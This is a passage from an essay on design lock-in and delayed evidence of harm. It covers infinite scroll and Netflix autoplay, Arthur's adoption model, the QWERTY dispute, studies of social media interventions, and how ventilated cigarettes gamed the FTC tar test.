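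Large sites shaped what users and developers expected. Scott had listed convention among the reasons most sites divided their lists into pages, and that convention changed as the big feeds did. In 2009 a new version of the Infinite Scroll plugin let users click for more content, as Twitter's and Facebook's feeds did at the time. Irish named the option after those two companies in *Infinite Scroll 1.4 Is Out. Twitter-style Now Supported!*

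Advertising then gave companies a reason to keep the designs. Google launched a new kind of image ad alongside its endless image results. Facebook counted a video as viewed after three seconds, whereas YouTube required 30, and Fortune (2015) noted that autoplay made it easy to collect views of videos nobody had really watched. In *Introducing autoplay video and a new standard for viewability*, Twitter told advertisers that autoplay had lowered the cost of each view in its tests. It charged for a promoted video once the whole video had been on screen for at least three seconds. When advertisers pay by the view, a company that turns autoplay off has fewer views to sell.

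### How early chance can settle a standard

Brian Arthur modelled this kind of reinforcement in his 1989 paper *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. In the model, people arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses between two technologies. Half naturally prefer one technology and half the other, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

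Suppose new websites choose between infinite scroll and numbered pages. Each site gives its preferred design a bonus of 2.5 points, and each earlier adopter adds 1 point to a design's value. A site that prefers pages then compares

- pages: 2.5 + the number of sites already using pages
- scrolling: the number of sites already using scrolling

A site that prefers another design will still choose scrolling once scrolling leads by more than 2.5 sites, which in practice means three. In general, if a site gets a bonus *g* from its preferred design and each adopter adds *r* to a design's value, the site gives up its preference when the other design's lead exceeds *g*/*r*.

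The table shows ten sites, five of each kind, and then the same ten in reverse order. The totals list scrolling first and pages second.

| Arrival | Prefers | Chooses | Total | Prefers (reversed) | Chooses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | scrolling | scrolling | 1–0 | scrolling | scrolling | 1–0 |
| 2 | scrolling | scrolling | 2–0 | pages | pages | 1–1 |
| 3 | pages | pages | 2–1 | pages | pages | 1–2 |
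| 4 | scrolling | scrolling | 3–1 | pages | pages | 1–3 |
| 5 | scrolling | scrolling | 4–1 | pages | pages | 1–4 |
| 6 | pages | scrolling | 5–1 | scrolling | pages | 1–5 |
| 7 | pages | scrolling | 6–1 | scrolling | pages | 1–6 |
| 8 | pages | scrolling | 7–1 | pages | pages | 1–7 |
| 9 | pages | scrolling | 8–1 | scrolling | pages | 1–8 |
| 10 | scrolling | scrolling | 9–1 | scrolling | pages | 1–9 |

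In both orders, one design leads by three after the fifth site arrives, and every later site chooses that design. By the hundredth site, scrolling leads 99 to 1 in one order and pages lead 99 to 1 in the other. If earlier adopters added no value, both orders would end with five sites for each design.

One design always wins eventually, because a lead that grows and shrinks at random will reach three. This takes nine arrivals on average, the square of the lead required. If the sites' own preferences were twice as strong, a design would need a lead of six to win, which would take 36 arrivals on average.

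Changing course also gets harder as more sites choose. In the first order, half a point would have been enough to get the sixth site to use pages, which it preferred. After ten sites, a newcomer that preferred pages would need 5.5 points, and after a hundred, 95.5. This is a small example of the Collingridge dilemma, since a small push works only while nobody can tell which way the market will go.

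In the model, adopters never change their minds and each new one adds as much value as the last. Neither assumption fits websites well. A site can redesign, and once the code is free and everyone knows how to scroll, it gains little when another site adopts infinite scroll. If the benefit of a larger following levelled off below 2.5 points, no lead would override anyone's preference, and both designs would survive. That is closer to what happened, since social feeds scroll endlessly while many other sites still use pages.

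### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard layout, whose history the economic historian Paul David told in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The layout dates from the 1870s, when the type bars of early typewriters tended to jam if a typist struck certain keys in quick succession. Later machines solved the problem, but by then typists were learning QWERTY because offices had it, and offices were buying QWERTY machines because typists knew it. Hardly anyone switched to the rival layout that August Dvorak and a colleague patented in 1936, although David cited U.S. Navy experiments from the 1940s as showing that its extra speed would repay the cost of retraining a typist within ten days of full-time work.

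The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy study had not compared the two groups of typists fairly, and that Dvorak had probably been involved in it. In a 1956 study for the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the American government, one group of typists retrained on Dvorak's layout while a QWERTY group got similar extra practice. The results did not justify switching. Liebowitz and Margolis added that large employers could have retrained their own typists and kept the gains, so the fact that they didn't suggests the gains were small.

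Their criticism of the evidence is convincing and makes QWERTY a poor example of costly lock-in, but it does not show that QWERTY won on merit. David could be right that accidents of timing decided which layout became standard, even if the losing layout was only slightly better. The main question is how much better the alternative is. We can't tell that from a design's survival, since people may keep a design because switching is too costly or because they like it.

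### Telling lock-in from preference

The companies' own A/B tests of infinite scroll cannot distinguish between these explanations, because time spent goes up whether people enjoy endless feeds or dislike them but find it hard to stop.

Cases in which switching was easy are more useful. Google added "continuous scroll" to its mobile web results in October 2021 and to desktop results in December 2022. *Google search redesign adds continuous scrolling* (Logan, 2021) compared the design to social media, although Google stressed that it was not infinite. In June 2024 Google began restoring separate pages of results. According to *Google dropping continuous scroll in search results* (Schwartz, 2024), Google said that this would make results faster and that loading more of them automatically had not led to significantly higher satisfaction. Lock-in was evidently weak there, and users had no strong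 preference for scrolling. But people use web search to find something and leave, as Williams's figures from 2005 suggest, so the result may not carry over to a feed.

Some people did want endless pages. Hanselman's *Infinite Scroll WebSites via AutoPagerize* describes a browser add-on that brought infinite scroll to sites that did not have it. Making the effort to change a default is better evidence of preference than keeping one. But it is weak evidence of what everyone else wanted, since people who install browser add-ons are unusual.

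The Netflix experiment is the closest to a proper test of whether a default matches what people prefer, because it made them try watching without autoplay. Afterwards, about half of the participants said they would turn autoplay back on and about a third planned to leave it off, according to the University of Chicago's *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay*. So the default had concealed a different preference for a sizeable minority. These were only stated plans, and participants' actual settings months later would be stronger evidence.

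A similar experiment on a social feed could randomly assign new users to pages or infinite scroll, let everyone try the other version after a few weeks, and then require them to choose with no option preselected. If both groups mostly chose the same design, that would suggest they preferred it. If each group mostly kept the design it started with, habit would explain more of the choice. The paged version would have to be as fast and well made as the scrolling one, or people would reject it for being slow or badly made rather than for having pages.

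Such an experiment would still cover only users, and companies have preferences too. In Arthur's model, a company that prefers pages would return to them if enough other companies did. A company that sells advertising in its feed may want to keep infinite scroll whatever its rivals do, because the design increases the time people spend on the feed. To tell which case applies, researchers would need to know whether infinite scroll would still increase the time users spend with a company if all of its rivals had given it up. If it would, an agreement among companies to return to pages would tend to collapse, because each company would profit from breaking it.

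## Why evidence of harm arrives late

Netflix had been autoplaying the next episode for almost eleven years before researchers measured the effect on viewing, in the summer of 2023. Critics had long argued, without measurements, that autoplay kept people watching. Some of the delay was neglect, since researchers could have run much the same experiment several years earlier, but other causes would have slowed even a determined researcher.

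### What delays the evidence

Some harms build slowly. Lung cancer usually follows decades of smoking, so a study of smokers' first few years would have missed it. Habits can also strengthen with use, so a feature that adds a few minutes of daily use at first may add more later, and a two-week test would miss any later increase.

A second cause is that researchers lack an unexposed comparison group. Once nearly everyone has a default, the people without it are those who turned it off or avoid the product, and they differ from typical users. Someone who switches off autoplay was probably already worried about how much they watched.

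Facebook's early rollout happened to allow a proper comparison, because from 2004 the site opened to one American college after another. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared student health surveys from before and after each college gained access. Their study, which *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) cites as evidence of modest harm to students' mental health, appeared in 2022, when Facebook was 18 years old.

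Companies also hold the best data. Facebook could test a longer feed in 2009 because it could randomly assign users to versions. Outside researchers have to recruit and pay volunteers and persuade them to install tracking software. In *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026), a one-week study of scrolling, 792 people registered, but most never installed the app and the final analysis covered 104. Allcott and colleagues want platforms to share data with independent researchers, voluntarily or by law.

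Services also combine many features, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one. *Don't Let Netflix Drive the Bus* (Schaffner, Stefanescu and colleagues, 2023) describes autoplay on Netflix alongside automatic previews, personalised rows and a list of the ten most popular titles. In the viewing records from the autoplay experiment, trailers, previews and other promotional clips made up less than 2% of viewing time but 46% of all viewings. When participants started a new title, they had already seen a clip for it 60% of the time. If viewing rises, the cause could be autoplay, the clips or better recommendations. Isolating the effect of one feature is even harder on social feeds, because infinite scroll comes with an algorithm that chooses the posts. Marshini Chetty, the senior researcher on the autoplay experiment, told the University of Chicago that it was one of the first to isolate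 a single feature of this kind.

Finally, products do not log the outcomes that matter most. Schaffner and colleagues interviewed 20 regular Netflix users, who often watched more than they had planned, partly because of autoplay and the lack of stopping cues. A viewing log doesn't record how much they planned to watch, or whether they enjoyed the fourth episode or slept through it. Companies can ask users about regret, sleep and mood, but those that judge their designs by time spent have little reason to.

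### The Netflix autoplay experiment

*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* screened 1,203 people online to find American adults who watched Netflix at least three times a week and had used the same account for at least six months. The researchers invited 92 of the 262 who qualified, and the analysis included 76.

For 10 to 17 days, 38 of these people kept autoplay off and 38 left it on. The setting applied to every device on the account. Participants installed a browser extension that checked whether they had changed it.

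The researchers got the viewing records without Netflix's cooperation. The EU's GDPR and the California Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, so each participant asked Netflix for theirs. The files usually arrived within two days and listed every title, with the time and length of each viewing. Because a file covers everyone who shares the account, the researchers built a web page that removed identifying details on the participant's computer before uploading anything, and they kept only the participant's own profile. About four in five participants lived in the eastern or central time zones, so Netflix evidently answers requests from people the California law doesn't cover.

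In the six months before the study, participants watched an average of about 50 minutes a day, in sessions of about 56 minutes. During the study, daily viewing rose in both groups, probably because taking part made people think about Netflix more often. It rose 21 minutes less among those without autoplay, so the experiment does not show that people who turn autoplay off will watch 21 minutes a day less than they used to.

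The result for sessions is easier to interpret. Sessions stayed about the same length in the group with autoplay and became shorter in the group without it, a difference of 17.6 minutes. The pause between episodes, which had averaged about a minute, grew by 24 seconds when people had to start the next one themselves. The time between sessions did not clearly change, so people stopped sooner but came back about as often. This fits the idea that the end of an episode is a stopping cue, since a slightly longer pause went with a much shorter session.

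Before the experiment, 95% of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix. All of them had autoplay on, yet 62% disagreed when asked whether they liked content to play automatically.

Afterwards, about half of the participants planned to turn autoplay back on, a third planned to leave it off, and 13% were undecided. One wanted it back to avoid getting out of bed to find the remote. Another said, "I like putting things back like they were", which sounds more like the default effect than a judgement about autoplay. One participant who noticed the change said that having to start each episode made it obvious how many they had watched.

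The experiment was short, and its volunteer sample was small. It also relied on Netflix's records, which show what was playing but not whether anyone was watching. To judge whether the changes were due to chance, the researchers compared them with 164 earlier periods of the same length, but these periods overlapped almost completely. Six months contain only about 16 separate 11-day periods, so the test was less precise than a comparison with 164 separate periods would have been. The researchers showed that autoplay lengthens viewing sessions, but they did not measure sleep, mood or regret over the following weeks, so the experiment leaves open whether the longer sessions harmed anyone.

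### Interrupting the scroll

Researchers have found the effects of infinite scroll harder to isolate because large platforms have not usually let users turn it off. Many researchers have instead built imitation feeds or added interruptions to real ones.

For *Design Frictions on Social Media* (2024), Ruiz, Molina León and Heuer built an imitation social media feed. Thirty students each read the same 30 posts on a phone. Half could scroll freely, and the other half had to react to each post, or press "not interested", before the next one appeared. The researchers then showed everyone a mixture of old and new posts and asked which they had seen. On a scale where zero means guessing, the students who had to react averaged 2.89 and the free scrollers averaged 1.20.

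People who had to react took almost nine minutes to get through the posts, compared with just over three for the free scrollers, so they may have remembered more simply because they looked for longer. Of the 15 students who had to react, eight found it frustrating and only three wanted the feature in more apps.

*Scrolling in the Deep* (Meinhardt, Rietzler and colleagues, 2025) tested break reminders on the phones of Americans who said they regretted scrolling too much. An app reminded them to take a break after 15 minutes of continuous scrolling. The 72 people who completed the week-long study kept scrolling for an average of three and a half minutes after the reminder, and in one case for more than an hour. They moderately resented the reminder, rating it 3.55 out of 5 for how much it threatened their freedom. Sleepy people minded it less but did not stop any sooner.

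Meinhardt and colleagues' 2026 study compared three interruptions on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube Shorts. After 15 minutes of scrolling, the app showed a pop-up, gradually obscured the screen with dots, or made the phone vibrate more and more strongly. Half of the pop-up sessions ended within seven seconds, compared with 28 seconds for the vibration and 56 for the dots. The earlier average of three and a half minutes is consistent with these medians because a few very long sessions raise an average a great deal but hardly affect the median.

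The pop-up worked immediately or hardly at all. People who ignored it and kept scrolling rated it much less favourably after about a minute, while ratings of the dots held up for more than two and a half minutes. The pop-up was most useful to people with little self-control. Interruptions that stopped people quickly could also frustrate them, so a company that wants to avoid complaints has a reason to choose weaker interruptions.

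Neither study had a group that scrolled without interruption, so we know how soon people stopped after a reminder, but not how soon they would have stopped anyway or whether they scrolled less overall. In the 2026 study, people resumed scrolling within five minutes in 13.7% of cases, though some may have done so because another interruption could earn them extra pay. People also get used to reminders and start to ignore them (habituation), but both studies lasted a week, too short to measure how quickly that happens.

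### Six seconds before opening an app

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) reports a longer experiment, with 269 people aged 13 to 17. It changed what happened when they opened a social media app and left the feeds alone. For two weeks, an app called one sec recorded how often and how long they used social media, which came to 3 hours and 19 minutes a day on average. The researchers then randomly assigned each of them to one of three prompts for four weeks:

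- The reflection group had to say why they were opening the app and how they felt, but only every fifth time.
- The planning group had to say each time how long they intended to stay, and got a reminder when that time was up.
- The waiting group had to wait six seconds each time, then confirm that they still wanted to go in.

Use fell by 31% in the planning group and 36% in the waiting group, and barely changed in the reflection group. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, a research paper on the same experiment, gives slightly larger reductions of 33.8% and 38.0%. The waiting group opened social media 59% less often but stayed 40% longer each time. The prompts seem to have removed many quick, habitual checks without shortening sessions once they had begun. Interrupting people as they open an app is therefore a poor test of how infinite scroll affects them once they are using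 it.

The researchers also estimated sleep, which apps do not usually record, from the gap between a participant's last use of social media at night and first use the next morning. They called this gap "potential sleep" because it shows when the phone was idle, not when its owner was asleep. It grew by about 16 minutes in the planning group and 15 in the waiting group. Participants' satisfaction with social media, their sense of connection to others and their well-being did not change.

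All three groups received a prompt, so the experiment had no untreated control group. The reflection group partly serves as one, because its members changed little over the same four weeks. All participants were volunteers, and 70% were girls. The researchers could not check whether participants had connected every social media app on their phones, and participants may have shifted their use to apps or devices that one sec did not record.

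### Why longer use is not yet harm

These experiments measure time, which is easy to record but is a poor measure of harm. The Danish teenagers cut their use by a third and reported feeling no better or worse. Either the time they gave up had been harmless, or a four-week study of 269 people was too short and too small to show a difference.

Allcott and colleagues try to separate the time people want to spend on apps from the time they don't. Economists define addiction as habit formation, in which using something now makes a person use it more later, combined with a self-control problem, in which people plan to cut down and then fail to. The researchers tested for both in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, using an app that recorded time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

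To test for habit, the researchers offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the control group. To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave some participants a tool for setting their own daily limits, with no payment for using it. Of these participants, 89% set limits, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. People would not need such a tool, or pay for it, if they could simply follow their plans.

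The researchers then put these results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. The estimate was under ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

This is the best available estimate of unwanted use, but it has limits. Participants came through Facebook advertisements, the study took place early in the pandemic, and short videos have since become much more common. The researchers also helped people set their limits, which probably increased the effect. Above all, the 31% covers every cause of a self-control problem, so it does not show how much of the unwanted time comes from each of infinite scroll, autoplay and messages from friends.

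Unwanted use also does not mean that people would be better off without the product. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year, while estimates of the benefit to users of a single platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year.

The researchers suggest a useful test for individual features. A feature is engaging if people deciding in advance would choose to have it, and addictive if they would choose to be without it but use it anyway. Both kinds increase time spent, so a company cannot distinguish them with its ordinary tests. Meinhardt and colleagues point out a similar weakness in EU guidelines on protecting minors, where the criterion for judging a measure is whether it deters minors from spending more time on a platform.

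### What happens when people cut down

Researchers can look for harm more directly by having people use social media less and seeing whether they feel better. In the 2020 experiment, people paid to cut down reported well-being 0.09 standard deviations higher than the control group, mainly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness, anxiety and depression did not clearly change. In an earlier study that Allcott and colleagues describe, people paid to leave Facebook for four weeks also reported an improvement of 0.09 standard deviations.

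The largest study of this kind covered about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users before the 2020 American election. People who stayed off one of the platforms for five weeks longer than other participants improved in well-being by about 0.05 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. That is a small effect for one person, but it could matter across hundreds of millions.

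In a 2018 study, Melissa Hunt and colleagues asked students at the University of Pennsylvania to limit Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes each a day. The students became less lonely, and those who had begun with high levels of depression became less depressed. Bradley, Howard and colleagues tried to replicate these results in four separate studies and failed, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*.

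The first three studies involved 644 iPhone users under 30, who had been spending nearly three hours a day on social media. The researchers asked some of them to limit this to about half an hour a day for three weeks. Only 10% of those people managed this in even one week. In the fourth study, with 229 people, the researchers raised the limit to an hour a day and sent daily reminders. More than half never stayed within the limit, and only two people did so every day. The people with limits did not feel better than those without in any of the studies.

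These results show that telling people to use social media less does not work well, at least when they have no particular wish to. Because hardly anyone cut back, the results cannot show what would happen if people did. People who are already distressed may respond differently. *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a one-hour daily limit helped young adults with symptoms of depression and anxiety. *How to reduce social media stress by leaning in* (UBC News, 2024) describes a six-week trial with 393 young Canadians who had mental health symptoms and were worried about social media. One group stopped using it, and another was taught to use it more deliberately, for example by choosing carefully whom to follow. Both groups compared themselves with others less often, which suggests that what people do on social media matters as well as how long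 they spend there.

### What short trials can miss

Many researchers take the small effects in these trials as evidence that social media cannot have caused much of the decline in American teenagers' mental health since about 2012. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) argues that the trials cannot settle this because they test something different.

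Most trials ask people who have used social media for years to stop for a few weeks, but its critics worry about teenagers who join and stay for years. Joining may cause changes that a short break does not undo. A teenager who has learned to compare herself constantly with others may go on doing so after she deletes the app. The effect of stopping could also grow over time, or fade as the novelty wears off, and a three-week trial is too short to show which.

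Felton's more important point is about scale. In a typical trial, one person stops while all her friends carry on. They still show her posts, their moods still affect hers, and she may miss the plans they make online. Felton therefore distinguishes the effect of one person stopping from the effect of everyone stopping. Write *Y*(own use, others' use) for a pupil's depression score, with 1 for using social media and 0 for not using it. The two effects are then

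- one person stops: *Y*(0, 1) − *Y*(1, 1)
- everyone stops: *Y*(0, 0) − *Y*(1, 1)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pupil's score (higher is worse) is 10, plus 1 point if she uses social media and 4 points if her schoolmates do. When everyone uses it, her score is 15. If she alone stops, it falls to 14, and a trial would measure an effect of one point. If the whole school stops, it falls to 10, a drop five times as large. Stopping alone could even make her feel worse if she lost touch with her friends, although everyone would benefit from stopping together.

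The evidence that such traps exist is reasonably good. Allcott and colleagues cite work by Leonardo Bursztyn and others, who found that users value social media when they consider only their own access, but that its overall value is negative after counting its effects on non-users. Some of these users would prefer the platform not to exist but stay because everyone else is there.

Felton's argument shows that small effects in trials are compatible with large collective harm. Felton acknowledges that it does not show the harm is large, and notes that economic conditions may also have affected teenagers' mental health. People who believe in the harm could use the argument to dismiss any disappointing trial. Felton proposes testing it by assigning whole schools at random, so that friends stop together. Even then, pupils would have friends at other schools, and many would ignore the request to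 stop.

### What a company could have measured at launch

Before a company launches a feature, nobody has it and the company decides who will get it, so the company can set up a comparison that outside researchers can't. It can keep a holdout group, a random set of users who stay on a different setting, to measure the default's effect. Companies already make such comparisons for short periods in A/B tests, but a holdout group stays in place for months or years after the launch.

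Studies need more people to detect smaller effects. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs about 16/*d*² people for a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations. Detecting the 0.05 effect found in the large Facebook and Instagram study would take about 6,400 people per group. With 38 people per group, as in the Netflix experiment, a single survey of mood could reliably detect only effects of about 0.65 or more, about 13 times the Facebook and Instagram effect.

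Netflix had more than 20 million streaming subscribers in 2012. If it had kept one in every thousand on the old setting, it would have had a holdout group of over 20,000, enough even if only a third of them answered questions. If autoplay had as large an effect then as it did in 2023, total viewing would have been lower by less than 0.05%. With that group and an equally large random sample of other subscribers, the company could have measured:

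- how much people planned to watch in the coming week, and how much they then watched
- whether they were glad, after a sample of sessions, to have watched for as long as they did
- how late they stopped at night, which Netflix's own logs would show
- whether any of these differences grew after a month, a year and three years

Comparing how much people planned to watch with how much they actually watched would help distinguish addictive features from engaging ones. If autoplay made people watch more than they had planned, that would suggest a self-control problem. If it raised planned and actual viewing by the same amount, they probably liked it.

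Some people in the holdout group would hear about the feature and ask for it. The company could give it to them and still compare everyone by the setting they were first assigned. That comparison would be fair, though it would understate the feature's effect. Users would also encounter autoplay on other services, so the first few years would give the clearest results. A holdout group delays a convenience for some users, but if the feature turned out to be harmful, they would have avoided the harm.

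The company would still have to publish the results or let outsiders see them. Netflix users can ask for their own viewing records, but no law described here entitles researchers to know which group a company put each user in.

Holding out scattered individuals would work for autoplay on Netflix, which people mostly use alone or with their families. It would work less well for infinite scroll on a social network, because the design may also affect what friends post and how often they are online. To measure that, a company could launch the feature a year earlier in some randomly chosen colleges or towns than in others, doing deliberately what Facebook did by accident. It would need many such places, because the precision of the result would depend more on how many places there were than on how many users each had.

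## Cigarette design and the tests and laws built around it

Cigarette makers never kept a holdout group either. Over about a century, they made cigarettes cheaper, milder and easier to inhale. After scientists had linked smoking with cancer, they also made cigarettes that seemed safer. Regulators built an official test around the design before anyone had measured how those later changes affected smokers, and Congress later wrote the test into law.

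### A smoke mild enough to inhale

In the nineteenth century, most Americans who used tobacco chewed it or smoked it in pipes and cigars. Cigar smoke is alkaline, which makes it harsh but lets nicotine pass through the lining of the mouth, so cigar smokers have little need to inhale. From about 1840, farmers in Virginia and North Carolina developed a method of drying tobacco in barns heated by metal flues, which preserved the sugar in the leaf and gave a milder, slightly acidic smoke. Little nicotine from acidic smoke passes through the mouth, so smokers have to inhale it, and the nicotine then reaches the brain from the lungs within seconds. The farmers wanted a pale, sweet leaf that sold for a high price, but its smoke also carried tar deep into the lungs and delivered nicotine in the way most likely to cause dependence.

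James Bonsack patented a rolling machine in 1881 that made about 200 cigarettes a minute, while a skilled worker made about four. James Duke, a North Carolina manufacturer, adopted it a few years later and cut his prices. Americans still smoked very few cigarettes in 1900, so cheap production alone had not created a mass habit. A larger change came in 1913, when R.J. Reynolds launched Camel, a blend of flue-cured leaf, sweetened burley and a little Turkish tobacco. Rivals soon sold similar blends, and this "American blend" became the standard cigarette.

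Manufacturers kept adjusting the recipe. Some added menthol, which cools the throat and makes smoke easier to inhale. From the 1960s, some also used ammonia compounds, which can make nicotine easier to absorb, though researchers dispute how much difference this makes in practice.

### Measuring a slow disease

In 1950 several research teams published studies comparing the smoking histories of people with and without lung cancer. In the British study, Doll and Hill interviewed 709 lung cancer patients and matched each with another hospital patient of the same sex and similar age. Of the 649 men with lung cancer, only two were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men without it. The odds of being a smoker were therefore about 14 times higher among the men with cancer (647 to 2, compared with 622 to 27). That figure is imprecise because there were so few non-smokers, but chance is very unlikely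 to explain the difference.

Smoking had become so common that it was hard to compare smokers with non-smokers. About 96% of the men without lung cancer smoked, so a smaller study might have found no non-smokers at all.

Lung cancer also developed slowly. Smoking per person in the United States peaked in 1963. Lung cancer among American men peaked in about 1990, according to *Post-puff respiration measures on smokers of different tar yield cigarettes*. A change to the cigarette could therefore take about 25 years to show its full effect on cancer rates.

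In January 1964 an expert committee advising the US Surgeon General reviewed about 7,000 articles and concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The committee described smoking as a habit rather than an addiction, a judgement that a Surgeon General's report reversed in 1988.

### How light cigarettes passed the test

Companies began changing cigarettes well before the 1964 report. They introduced the modern filter in the 1950s as the evidence on cancer grew, according to *Cigarettes Butts and the Case for an Environmental Policy*. By 1960, about half the cigarettes Americans bought had filters. Filters trapped some of the tar, the sticky residue that contains many cancer-causing substances, so most scientists expected them to help. In 1966, the U.S. Public Health Service concluded that cigarettes with less tar and nicotine were probably less harmful.

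In 1967 the FTC, the consumer protection agency, began measuring tar and nicotine with a smoking machine so that smokers could compare brands. It used a procedure that tobacco company chemists had devised in the 1930s. The machine took a 35-millilitre puff lasting two seconds, once a minute, until the cigarette had burned to a set distance from the filter. The FTC published the results, and from the early 1970s companies printed them in advertisements.

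Manufacturers then found a cheap way to lower the machine readings. They put rings of tiny holes in the paper around the filter, so that each puff drew in fresh air and diluted the smoke. The machine's holder left the holes open, but smokers often covered them with their lips or fingers. They could also take larger or more frequent puffs. Because they depended on nicotine, they tended to adjust their smoking, often without noticing, until they got their usual amount, a behavior researchers call compensation.

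The table uses invented but plausible numbers for a light cigarette with ventilation holes that make each puff half air. It assumes that every millilitre of smoke is equally strong, which is only roughly true.

| Who smokes it | Air in each puff | Puffs | Size of puff | Smoke inhaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, regular cigarette | none | 10 | 35 ml | 350 ml |
| Machine, light cigarette | 50% | 10 | 35 ml | 175 ml |
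| Person, light cigarette, puffing harder | 50% | 14 | 50 ml | 350 ml |
| Person, light cigarette, holes covered | none | 10 | 35 ml | 350 ml |

The official figure for the light cigarette would be half that of the regular one, but a smoker could get the same smoke from both. People who smoked regular cigarettes also took bigger puffs than the machine did, so the test understated their intake too. But it understated intake most for the cigarettes with the most diluted smoke, which made the ranking of brands misleading.

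Blood and saliva tests confirmed this. Martin Jarvis and colleagues (2001) estimated British smokers' nicotine intake from cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. Smokers of the weakest brands took in about 1.17 milligrams per cigarette, slightly less than smokers of the strongest brands but eight times the 0.14 milligrams the machine had measured.

In a review published that year, Monograph 13, the U.S. National Cancer Institute concluded that fifty years of changes to cigarette design had brought no clear benefit to public health, and that smokers could learn little from the FTC's figures about how much tar they would get. It also found that many smokers had switched to low-tar brands out of concern for their health, some of them instead of quitting.

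Smokers who believed the tar and nicotine numbers on a light brand kept smoking, with about the same exposure as before, while those who quit because of the 1964 Surgeon General's report cut their risk.

### Why the test lasted 41 years

The FTC said in 1967 that no two people smoke alike and that the machine did not measure what anyone inhaled. It wanted a uniform comparison between brands. The expected benefit looked reasonable in 1970, when *The Epidermis and the Respiratory Tract as Bioassay Systems in Tobacco Carcinogenesis* predicted that smokers would be less likely to get lung cancer than in 1950 unless they smoked more cigarettes. That prediction did not account for the fact that people could get more smoke out of each cigarette.

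A test can entrench a design by rewarding it. A company that reduced the nicotine smokers actually took in risked losing them. Philip Morris test-marketed Next, a cigarette with almost no nicotine, around 1990 and soon gave it up. A company that added ventilation holes in the filter got a low official figure and kept its customers. Competition over the figures therefore favoured cigarettes that delivered little smoke to the testing machine but plenty to smokers.

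The FTC did act against one brand, Barclay, which Brown & Williamson sold as having one milligram of tar. In the early 1980s, rivals complained that smokers' lips flattened the air channels in Barclay's filter. The FTC agreed that the machine understated the brand's tar, and the company had to stop making the one-milligram claim. But the FTC kept the method for ordinary ventilated filters, even though the psychologist Lynn Kozlowski and colleagues had shown in 1980 that smokers covered the air holes in those.

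Companies also used the official test as a legal defence. When smokers sued over light cigarettes, Philip Morris argued that the case belonged in federal court because the FTC had supervised the testing so closely that the company was in effect acting for the federal government. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 2007.

A better test was available by then. Since 2000, Canada had required companies to report a second set of results from a test that used 55-millilitre puffs every 30 seconds and covered the ventilation holes. This test does not match how people smoke either, but it removes most of the holes' effect on the results. The FTC withdrew its approval of the old method in 2008, seven years after Monograph 13, and did not adopt another. The 2009 law banned words such as "light" and "mild" from packs, and manufacturers replaced them with colours, renaming Marlboro Lights as Marlboro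 Gold, for example.

### Ventilation and a different cancer

Light cigarettes may also have changed the kind of lung cancer smokers get. Squamous cell carcinoma usually starts in the large airways near the centre of the lungs, and adenocarcinoma usually further out. In 1950 Americans had about one adenocarcinoma for every 18 squamous cell cancers, according to *Post-puff respiration measures*. By 1995 the ratio was about 1 to 1.3.

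One proposed mechanism, described in *Diagnosing Lung Cancer*, is that smokers of filtered cigarettes take bigger and deeper puffs and that filters make the smoke particles smaller, so more of the smoke settles in the outer lung. But tobacco blends also changed over the same period. According to *Polonium and Lung Cancer*, the amount of NNK in smoke, which causes adenocarcinoma in animals, rose by nearly 50% in the last quarter of the twentieth century.

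Part of the shift toward adenocarcinoma could reflect a fall in squamous cell cancer. *Filter cigarette smoking and lung cancer risk* compared 356 Japanese male smokers who had lung cancer with 162 other male smokers. Men who had smoked only filtered cigarettes had a lower risk of both cancers than men who had also smoked unfiltered ones, although the reduction was smaller for adenocarcinoma. Among men under 54, filtered cigarettes were associated with a higher risk of adenocarcinoma. Among men aged 65 or more, the type of cigarette made no apparent difference to the type of cancer. Smoking has also declined in many countries, and adenocarcinoma is more common than squamous cell cancer among people who have never smoked. Adenocarcinoma now outnumbers squamous cell cancer among men in 150 countries, according to *Conditional dependence of the “male–SCC, female–ADC” teaching heuristic in lung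 cancer*.

The Surgeon General's 2014 report concluded that smokers' risk of adenocarcinoma had risen since the 1960s because of changes in cigarettes. It considered the evidence against ventilated filters and NNK suggestive, but not enough to say which changes were responsible. In 2017 Min-Ae Song and colleagues argued that ventilation had contributed to the increase and that the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should consider banning it. About half a century after ventilated filters appeared, then, researchers had good evidence that the filters gave smokers no real protection and weaker evidence that they did additional harm.

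### What the companies knew

In December 1953 the heads of the main American tobacco companies met in New York to plan a response to the cancer research. The following month they published an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, denying there was proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promising to pay for research. For decades afterwards they described the question as open, a strategy that a 1969 internal paper at Brown & Williamson summarized as "Doubt is our product."

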